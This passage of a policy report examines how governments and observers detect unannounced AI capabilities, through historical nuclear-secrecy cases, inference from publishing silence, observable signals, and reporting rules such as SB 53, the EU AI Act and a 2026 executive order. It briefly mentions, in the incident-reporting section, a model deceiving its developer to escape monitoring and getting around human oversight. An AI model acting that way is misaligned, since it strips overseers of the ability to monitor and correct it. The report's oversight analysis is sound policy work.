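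How much of R1 DeepSeek copied from OpenAI is unclear. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, so it already had one of the main ingredients. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied having trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, though it acknowledged that web text in its training data might include some AI-written answers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes R1 as the work of a laboratory that was "extremely quick to pivot" to reasoning models. If DeepSeek pivoted because of o1, it may have learned from OpenAI mainly that this approach worked.

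### Does it help to know that something is possible?

People who favour secrecy often argue that announcing a result helps rivals even if the announcement contains no method. Rivals who know that a problem has a solution won't give up as early and can justify spending more on it, which raises q in the formula. Others may join them, which raises n. If an announcement doubled both in the earlier example, eight rivals would each work at a rate of 0.1, and the average wait for a rediscovery would fall from five months to five weeks.

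The o1 case fits this, since three companies released reasoning models within 100 days. But OpenAI's rivals might have built theirs about as soon if OpenAI had said nothing, because their base models had become good enough at about the same time and some of the necessary techniques were already public. OpenAI also disclosed more than the fact that such models were possible, since its remarks about reinforcement learning gave rivals a rough idea of which methods to try.

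Public-key cryptography allows a slightly better comparison, because two groups learned that it was possible and then had to find a method. At GCHQ, Ellis proved in January 1970 that people could in principle exchange secret messages without a shared key, but his colleagues failed to find a practical method for almost four years. Cocks, a new recruit, then heard about the problem and reportedly solved it in an evening. In the open literature, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described what such a system would need in November 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had found one five months later.

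The people at GCHQ who had known longest that a solution existed evidently needed more than that knowledge to find one. In both places, success came soon after the right newcomers heard about the problem, which suggests that an announcement does more by raising n than by raising q. Two cases can't establish this, and the outsiders also benefited from several years' progress in computing.

Announcing a result without the method plausibly helps rivals reproduce it sooner. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but nobody has measured its size. AI companies could supply better evidence, because they sometimes announce that a model has solved a problem before they show the proof. If rivals kept dated records of when they started work on each problem, researchers could estimate how much an announcement helps by comparing how quickly rivals solved those problems and others that looked equally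 hard but had no announced solution. Until then, an estimate that such an announcement shortens a company's lead by weeks is about as well supported as an estimate of months.

The December disclosure of cryptographic weaknesses may have a fairly large effect on how quickly others gain the capability, because rivals with similar models can now try the same search, much more confident that it will succeed.

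### Staff moves and theft

Employees know things that never appear in a paper, such as which promising ideas failed. California law makes it very hard for companies to stop staff from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco laboratory on Friday and start at another on Monday. Trade-secret law forbids the researcher from taking documents or using confidential methods, but the researcher will still remember which approach worked.

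In the summer of 2025, when Meta's models had fallen well behind, it hired several OpenAI researchers, including some who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI scores at 155 on its index of general capability, one point below the version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Meta therefore caught up within nine or ten months of the hires. But it also spent enormous sums on computing power in that time, and much of the knowledge about reasoning models was public by then, so the new staff were not the only reason it caught up.

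Theft can be much quicker, at least if the thief gets the model itself. In February 2023, Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. A thief who takes designs still has to build something with them, which is slower but may go unnoticed for longer. US prosecutors say that Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in May 2022. Google found out 19 months later, in December 2023.

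## What silence, leaks and indirect evidence can show

Outsiders can sometimes infer a company's hidden findings from indirect evidence, such as what its teams have stopped publishing, whom it hires or how much electricity it uses. In the best-known inference of this kind, a Soviet physicist concluded in 1942 that the United States had a secret atomic bomb project, because American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei.

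### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, had been trying to bring about that silence since early 1939. If a splitting nucleus released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, and perhaps make a bomb possible. Szilard did not want Nazi Germany to read about this possibility. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, reconstructs his campaign from letters, telegrams and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard raised the idea of secrecy with him.

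By mid-March the Columbia physicists and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had separately found that fission releases neutrons. Fermi gave way to his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Joliot's team had already published, but nobody had published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. On 31 March Szilard's circle proposed a pact by telegram. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish priority, the journals would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate only among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to support the pact, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

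Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact. If others published first, the team might also lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power, which it thought much closer than a bomb. A news report probably added to its doubts by wrongly suggesting that Americans had already announced the same discovery, when they had seen a different and less important kind of neutron. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

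Szilard's idea succeeded a year later, without government involvement, as France was falling. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee held back the sensitive ones and expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so the authors would keep priority.

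This censorship hid at least one important result. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of.

### Flerov's inference

Soviet physicists relied heavily on foreign journals. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, written in February 1941, argued for military research on atomic energy and cited recent papers, most of which had appeared abroad. Georgy Flerov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, kept looking for such papers after he joined the air force. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, they had appeared regularly before the war and then vanished. He concluded that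 other countries were working on a bomb and wrote to several scientists and officials, and to Stalin in April 1942.

Flerov may also have noticed that no American had responded to his discovery. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a Soviet scientist's recollection that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that there was an American project.

Historians disagree about how much the letters achieved. Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for wartime science, later recalled them as an essential reason for the Soviet programme. But it is unclear whether Stalin saw the one addressed to him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva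 and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, date the first such intelligence to autumn 1941, months before Flerov wrote to Stalin. On 28 September 1942, the Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume.

Flerov was right that there was an American project, but he could not tell from the silence how far it had got. Fermi's team did not run the first reactor until December 1942. Flerov's letter came 22 months after Breit's censorship began, but it still gave 39 months' warning of the first American bomb test.

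The same reasoning would have misled an American reading Soviet journals. Soviet nuclear research was suspended in 1941 because most physicists had moved to other war work, so a shortage of Soviet papers after that would not have been a sign of secrecy.

### How much to infer from silence

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a team has made a breakthrough. A team with a breakthrough stays silent 80 percent of the time, to protect its lead. A team without one stays silent 40 percent of the time, perhaps because it has nothing to report.

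Out of 1,000 such teams, 100 have a breakthrough, and 80 of those are silent. Of the other 900, 360 are silent. So 80 of the 440 silent teams, or about 18 percent, have a breakthrough. Of the 560 teams that publish, 20, or about 4 percent, have one.

A shortcut is to multiply the odds of a breakthrough by the ratio of the chance of silence with a breakthrough to the chance of silence without one. The ratio here is 80/40, or 2, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, which is again 18 percent. If a team is silent 80 percent of the time with or without a breakthrough, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

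| Kind of team | Silent with a breakthrough | Silent without one | Chance of a breakthrough after silence | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly open | 80% | 40% | 18% | 4% |
| Normally publishes | 90% | 5% | 67% | 1% |
| Routinely secretive | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The middle row is a guess at the situation in nuclear physics before the war. Physicists had been publishing quickly and competing for priority, so an ordinary lull was unlikely to explain why a whole subject had disappeared. Breit's committee hid the results, but it also made it easier to infer that a project existed.

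Most AI companies are closer to the bottom row, because they routinely hold back models and papers, whether or not these contain anything dramatic. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous and Cook, both at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Pruet warn that a lack of public disclosures "should not provide comfort", because other countries would keep a strategically valuable breakthrough secret. An observer can't treat the silence as evidence of a breakthrough either.

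The United States had this problem with the Soviet bomb. The programme was secret, so American estimates of when it would succeed varied widely (Holloway 1996, *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*). The Americans learned of the first Soviet test, in August 1949, only because they had just built a system to detect distant nuclear explosions. The Soviet Union said nothing until President Truman announced the test three weeks later. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace that distant instruments could detect.

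A change in what a company publishes could still be informative. If it went on publishing about mathematics and biology but stopped publishing about cryptography, general secrecy would not explain the difference. But the company might have abandoned cryptography after its progress stalled. A company could also hide a change by continuing to publish minor papers, as Andrew Wiles did while he worked on Fermat's Last Theorem.

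### When an author stops publishing

It takes a long time to notice that one researcher has stopped publishing. A researcher who publishes three papers a year on average, at random times, has a 22 percent chance of publishing nothing in a given six months and a 5 percent chance of publishing nothing in a given year. An observer watching 200 such researchers should expect about ten to have a blank year by chance. Others will stop publishing because they have become managers, fallen ill or left research.

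A group's silence is easier to interpret than one researcher's. If five such researchers publish independently, there is only about a 2 percent chance that none of them publishes for three months. This is part of the reason Flerov could learn so much from a whole field. But papers already at a journal may keep appearing for months after the work becomes secret, and five people who move to the same company may all stop publishing because of its policy.

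### Other signs an outsider can watch

The timings in this table are rough judgements.

| Signal | What it could reveal | How early | Common false alarm | How a company could hide or fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors who stop publishing | The subject of secret work | Months to years after the work becomes secret | A new job or a dead end | Publish minor papers |
| Hiring | A new line of research | Months before any results | Safety work on the same subject | Recruit privately or post misleading adverts |
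| Computing purchases and power use | The scale of future models | A year or more before launch | Extra capacity for customers | Large sites are hard to hide, but plans are easy to exaggerate |
| Unexplained benchmark entries | Some abilities of a nearly finished model | Days or weeks before launch | A test version that never goes on sale | Test privately or tune a model for the benchmark |
| Staff statements | What impresses or worries insiders | Weeks or months before launch | Marketing or a personal grievance | Enforce confidentiality or encourage boasting |
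| Rumours | The rough subject of a finding | Days to months before disclosure | Exaggeration | Spread a false story |
| Forecasting markets | A likely launch date | Weeks or months before launch | Many traders acting on one rumour | Place large bets |

Computing is the hardest of these to hide, because a large data centre needs land, building permits and a power supply. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers project, launched in 2025, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of large sites and when they will open. Its researchers can sometimes estimate a site's power use from the cooling equipment visible from above.

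Others use information about chips to estimate the size of models. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Nesov noted that Google's Ironwood chips would come in groups with at least 50 terabytes of shared memory and that both Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have access to them. He inferred that their leading models could have tens of trillions of parameters by the end of 2026, about ten times as many as existing models. His reasoning was that a company can run a very large model efficiently only if the model fits in the memory of closely connected chips.

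This kind of estimate puts a rough ceiling on how large a model a company can run. It doesn't show what such a model can do, or even whether the company has built one, since the same chips could be serving more customers with an older model. Some advances also need too little computing power to show up in a power bill. The Berkeley researchers who reproduced part of DeepSeek's reasoning method spent less than $30.

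Job adverts can appear earlier than results because a company has to recruit people before they can do the work. But a company that advertises for cryptographers might have found an attack, be looking for one, or just be upgrading its own encryption. An unusual cluster of senior hires is better evidence because it is more expensive to fake.

Unexplained benchmark entries give a more direct view. In late April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May and confirmed that it had been testing a version there under a similar name. Anyone who had tried it had about two weeks' notice of roughly how good the new model would be.

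The tested model may not be the one the public gets, though. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena ranking for Llama 4 Maverick that it had earned with an experimental version tuned for conversation. A company that wants to keep a model's dangerous ability secret also has no reason to enter that model in a public contest.

### Leaks and the people who read them

WaveSpeed's *GPT-5.6 Just Showed Up in OpenAI's Codex Logs* (2026), a blog post by an AI vendor, reports that in May 2026 a researcher spotted a single reference to GPT-5.6 in the logs of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, before it disappeared from later logs. By 13 May traders on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, put the chance of a public release by 30 June at 89 percent.

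OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, 44 days after that date, but didn't release the model generally until 9 July, nine days after the traders' deadline. A single miss doesn't show that 89 percent was a bad estimate, particularly as traders could hardly have foreseen in May that the US government would ask for a limited preview first.

The leaked log entry gave outsiders about six weeks' notice that a model with that name existed, but it contained nothing about the model's hacking ability. The market was similarly limited because traders were betting on a launch date. A bet on whether a company secretly has a capability is harder to settle because the company may never disclose the answer. Employees who know the answer could make the price more accurate by trading, though they would probably be breaking their employer's rules.

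People who read leaks can also reach the right conclusion by accident. In early 1939, a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris addressed to another physicist, and Szilard learned of its short message that Joliot's experiments were secret. He inferred that Joliot was working on fission and wrote to him about secrecy. Joliot was working on fission by then, but Weart points out that he had started only after the intended recipient left Paris, so the telegram may well have been about something else. An observer who judged the source only by whether Szilard's conclusion was correct would have trusted it too much.

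Secret documents can be misleading too. Lavrenty Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, feared that Britain had planted the reports his spies brought him. Soviet scientists later received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but they checked everything in it themselves because they couldn't be sure it was reliable.

Staff statements are hard to check for a different reason. Employees often can't give details without breaking confidentiality agreements, so outsiders hear that a model is "far more powerful" but not in what way. Legal protection for whistleblowers might let employees be more specific, at least to officials. Rumours lose further detail as they spread. The code-breaking rumour of November 2026 became a story about factoring within days.

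Combining several weak signals can help if they are independent. Starting from a 10 percent chance, three independent signals that each double the odds raise them from 1:9 to 8:9, which is a chance of about 47 percent. But if a staff member's hint starts a rumour and traders then bet on the rumour, the observer has seen one signal three times, and the chance rises only to about 18 percent.

### Forecasting from papers and patents

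Governments have also tried to detect new technologies by analysing scientific literature on a large scale. The largest such effort was probably Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), run in the 2010s by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. Its teams built software to process papers and patents in several languages and predict which ideas would become prominent.

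In a large test published in 2016, a team led by Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University tried to predict the future impact of technical terms. The researchers used the full text of 3.8 million articles and the titles, citations and other basic details of 48 million. The full text produced better predictions than the basic details alone, and combining the two worked best. How authors write about a new method apparently provides information that citation counts don't.

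Dewey Murdick, who had managed FUSE, later joined Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2020 he, Richard Klavans and Kevin Boyack tested a method that groups papers into small research communities and predicts which ones will grow exceptionally fast over the next three years. Across hundreds of thousands of past forecasts, its accuracy beat the benchmarks set for FUSE in six of nine major fields. CSET's Map of Science applies similar methods to current research.

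The software can analyze only published papers, so the three years of warning start after the hidden period has ended and run until the number of papers grows. These methods can pick out a promising subject among thousands, which is useful to an agency deciding what to study, but they can't find a result that nobody has published. They are also least suited to detecting a single sudden discovery. The 2017 paper on the transformer would have looked like one more paper on machine translation until other researchers began to build on it.

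There are further delays in the data. Papers may spend months in review, although researchers can shorten this delay by posting preprints without waiting for a journal. Citations take longer to accumulate. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing date. If the company in the hospital example had applied for a patent on 1 January, the day of its discovery, the application would have become public on 1 July of the following year, seven months after the capability had spread.

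Some patents stay secret for longer. In the 1930s Szilard persuaded the British government to keep his patent on chain reactions secret, so even a perfect search of published patents would have missed it.

### Estimating what a company has not announced

An observer who can't see a company's internal models can estimate their abilities by extending the trend in public ones. In August 2025 AI Frontiers cited estimates by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that GPT-5 had about a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The length of task that models could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. On that trend, an internal model three months ahead of GPT-5 would have managed tasks of about 2.7 hours, and one nine months ahead about 4.9 hours.

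The calculation gives an observer a reasonable starting point when a company says nothing. But it assumes the hidden models follow the public trend, so it would miss a sudden jump until the company disclosed it. It is also a poor guide to particular skills, such as designing pathogens, that may improve much faster or slower than programming.

Observers can also do the research themselves. In autumn 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania began studying the official American report on the atomic bomb and worked out details it omitted (Physics Today, 2012). They had no access to the secret work and relied on their knowledge of physics.

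Generous and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, on a much larger scale. Government laboratories could once use their own scientists' progress to judge what rivals might discover, but they can't do this if rivals have AI systems searching through ideas that people have not considered. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Most would be useless, but a computer can easily check whether any of them works. They want the United States to run such searches itself to find out which threats are possible.

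The near-simultaneous proofs of late 2026 suggest that similar models tend to find similar things. An agency with a model close to the frontier could therefore run its own searches to learn something about what the companies are likely to have found, even if they disclose nothing. Failing to find anything would be weaker evidence. If there is a 10 percent chance that a company has found a weakness, and the agency's search would find the same weakness half the time, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance only to about 5 percent. If the company's internal model is far ahead of the agency's, the search would succeed less often, and an unsuccessful one would be even weaker evidence.

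## Reporting rules and inside access: learning before publication

An AI company knows far more about what its own models can do than the little that outsiders can learn from job adverts and power bills. Under several laws and voluntary agreements, companies now share some of that knowledge with officials. How early officials hear depends mainly on which event triggers the report.

The hospital example from the start of the report, with discovery on 1 January and announcement on 1 June, shows how much the trigger matters. Suppose outsiders also get access to the model on 1 June.

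| What triggers the report | When officials hear | Warning time if spread comes on 1 December | Warning time if spread comes on 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discovery, with three days to report it | 4 January | 11 months | 3 months |
| A scheduled test | 1 February | 10 months | 2 months |
| The end of a quarter | 31 March | 8 months | 1 day |
| A planned release, 30 days ahead | 2 May | 7 months | −1 month |
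| The release itself | 1 June | 6 months | −2 months |

A report triggered by the size of a training run might arrive before the discovery, but officials would learn only that a large model was coming. With a report triggered by an incident, they would learn something only if something went wrong.

### Reports tied to a release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of those risks. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, so a company can use a model in-house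 without publishing a report on it.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026. Most large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply, although Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most advanced models by the time they put it on the European market, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The AI Office therefore gets more detail than the public, but seldom much sooner.

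The US government can get earlier access to AI models under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is in development. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order says that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a compulsory licence.

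Outsiders know little about how this works in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the administration had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covers and whether companies that join can still share models with foreign governments. If they can't, an ally that relies on its own tests of American models could lose its early warning.

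A voluntary framework also doesn't cover any company that doesn't join. In June, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others were already doing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that agencies might define covered models too narrowly, or have too little time to find the risks.

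The Congressional Research Service also warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems could attract hackers. An agency can reduce this risk by testing models on the company's own computers and keeping only the results. Anyone who stole the results would learn what a model could do but could not use them to run it.

### Models that nobody plans to release

The 30 days in the executive order count back from a planned release. *Under the Radar*, a 2026 paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that the best models can therefore escape government testing. It estimates that in early 2026 the models known only to company staff were about two months ahead of public ones. If a company used a model in-house for two months before sharing it with partners, and gave the government the full 30 days, officials would first see the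 model after about a month of in-house use. If the company never planned to share the model, officials might not see it at all.

The institute's main example comes from June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The department had reportedly learned that users could get around the models' safeguards. According to some reports, a successor to Mythos finished training later that month, and the restrictions did not cover it. The institute also mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It has never released a model, so the government cannot see its work.

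Theft makes this gap more dangerous. A foreign government that stole an undisclosed model would have better hacking tools than the American agencies trying to stop it. The institute also worries about employees, and stresses that more than half of the researchers at leading companies are foreign nationals. That figure is weak evidence of who would misuse a model, and the case for telling the government doesn't depend on it.

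The institute proposes three remedies. Agencies could interpret the order's phrase "model(s) under development" to include in-house models. The president could require companies to give the government access to them. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their in-house models' test scores, computing use and weaknesses. In each case, a company would have to disclose any model that matched or beat its own best on the classified tests.

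This threshold would be hard to evade but could create a lot of work. A leading company's best model may improve every week, and a company far behind would have to report models weaker than products already on sale. Officials could avoid most of this work by asking for a report only when a model passes a fixed level, and again whenever it improves by a stated amount.

California already requires something like the regular reports. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They send these summaries every three months unless they choose another reasonable schedule and tell the office. Their published frameworks must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

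The state sees only the company's summary, and other observers don't see even that, because the summaries are exempt from California's public-records law. The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, covering only a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company in the hospital example might decide that its model doesn't meet this threshold and leave the attacks out of its summary.

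### The size of a training run

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 in about three days. If the full training run took three months, the Commission could learn of the model well before it was finished.

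The United States previously had a similar rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their safety test results. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. SB 53 uses the same threshold to decide which developers it covers, but does not require them to report when a training run passes it.

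Training size is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it is a poor guide to particular abilities. A notice sent in the first week of training can't describe skills the model doesn't have yet. A company can also add a dangerous skill later with relatively little computing power, or discover one in a model it reported a year earlier.

The EU rule may not cover in-house models either. The Act's obligations apply to companies that put a model on the European market, and its preamble is ambiguous about internal use. One sentence exempts models used for purely internal processes, but under the next, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

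### When something goes wrong

Incident rules have the shortest deadlines.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
| California, SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
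| EU code of practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Companies that break it face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress has tried before to override state AI laws. It could still override both states' rules.

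The definition of an incident matters more to an observer than the reporting deadline. In California, the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Someone could steal the model in the hospital example and study it for months before the company had to tell the state. The EU code is far more useful because it counts the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach and requires a report within five days.

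SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Officials could learn of such a case before anyone is hurt. But a company can have a dangerous model for a year without an incident, and these rules would not require anyone to report it.

### Test results, and the temptation not to test

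Companies could report a capability when a model passes a set score on a test. The classified tests under Executive Order 14409 could be used this way for hacking, though they don't cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. The America First Policy Institute wants similar tests for those dangers as they become more serious.

If a company must report a bad result, it may prefer not to test. Suppose that learning about a dangerous ability early would save a company $5 million in later repairs, but reporting it would cost $8 million in delays. The company is then better off not testing, however likely the model is to have the ability. If the chance is 50 percent, the company loses an average of $1.5 million by testing, plus the cost of the test.

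A penalty would change this only if it were large enough. Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That would be too small here even if the company were certain to be caught. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so they are much more likely to be large enough.

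Regulators can also take the decision away from the company by fixing test dates in advance, or by requiring a test each time training has used a set amount of additional computing power. The EU code moves in this direction by having signatories run lighter evaluations at points they define in advance. A regulator could also ask companies to list the tests they have not run. An official who read that a company had not tested its best model for hacking since March would know to look into that capability.

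### Reporting the discovery itself

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system in which companies and researchers would report dangerous capabilities soon after finding them. The system is a fuller version of the one Kraprayoon and colleagues describe in their memo, and it borrows from the way security researchers report software flaws in confidence.

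In the hospital example, the finder would be the company whose staff saw the model write working attacks in January. A finder could also be an independent researcher who noticed the ability in a released model. The finder would report the ability to a coordinator, a clearinghouse that Congress would set up inside the government. Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary.

The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to a working group of agencies responsible for that kind of danger, with one agency in the lead. For the hospital attacks, the group might include cybersecurity and health agencies. The defenders are these agencies and anyone else who can reduce the danger. The agencies could ask the record-software suppliers to write patches, while the AI company restricted access to the model and the cloud providers running it tightened their security. All of this would happen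 before the public heard about the capability.

The coordinator's hardest job would be sorting the reports. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to report too much if they fear punishment for leaving something out, and too little if they aren't sure the law protects what they send. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a year and ten describe a serious danger. If the coordinator recognises 90 percent of the serious reports and wrongly passes on 5 percent of the rest, defenders get nine real warnings and about 50 false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that government and industry agree on common terms for describing and ranking capabilities. Many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague.

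A government that learns of a capability early might also keep it for its own use. The America First Policy Institute calls hacking abilities at the level of Mythos 5 "must-haves" for national security agencies. The NSA both spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, so it could have reason to delay warning the hospital suppliers. Soghoian raised the same concern about the undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses. Such a delay would be harder if a civilian coordinator had to tell the suppliers by a deadline that only a senior official outside the NSA could extend.

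The United States has not built this system. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, but its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for it for 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI privately reported the cryptographic weaknesses without a coordinator of the kind that O'Brien and colleagues propose. That shows companies will sometimes report a discovery voluntarily, but these weaknesses threatened nearly everyone, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies would have less reason to report a capability that gave them an advantage.

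### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders who work inside a company may hear about a discovery without waiting for a formal report. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to bring in outside auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

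*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor checks it independently. A committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

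The accord had no dates until December, when the companies accepted the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance.

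These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. For early warning, the accord's larger weakness is that the auditors report to the company's own board. Under the terms Mascellino describes, an auditor could find that a company had discovered a serious capability without anyone in government hearing about it.

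A company could go further and let outside evaluators work alongside its staff, with much the same access to its internal models. US bank regulators similarly station examiners inside large banks. Resident evaluators could notice a new ability while staff were still testing it, or notice that the company had skipped a test.

But bank examiners have legal powers, while a company could ask evaluators to leave if they were there only at its invitation. A small team also couldn't read everything that a large company's employees and AI agents produce, so it might miss a discovery that nobody pointed out.

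How much anyone else learned would depend on the evaluators' contract. A company might reasonably insist on removing details that would help attackers or competitors, but outside readers may want those details most. The contract could still let the evaluators report those details confidentially to a government agency.

An organisation with evaluators at two rival companies could be the first outsider to notice that both had the same undisclosed finding. Its confidentiality agreements might stop it from telling anyone, so the companies would need to agree in advance to let it report the match to a named official without describing either company's method.

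### Employees who speak up

Employees may know about a capability that their company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on any investigation.

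An engineer on another team who happens to see the hospital attacks may not qualify for this protection, though California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists, so it would not have covered those who spoke anonymously to Mills in November. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers in 2025, but Congress remains deadlocked over AI legislation.

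Having a powerful model isn't illegal, and a careful company may be handling it well. An employee who sees no wrongdoing has little reason to risk their career by reporting the model. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a company that ignores a danger than to routinely report discoveries.

### A sealed registry of findings

Another way to record AI discoveries, which nobody has tried, would be modeled on the Protein Data Bank, where scientists deposit a structure before publishing it. An AI company could deposit a dated description of each important finding in a sealed registry. The registry would publish the description after a fixed period, perhaps two years, unless officials judged that publication was still too dangerous.

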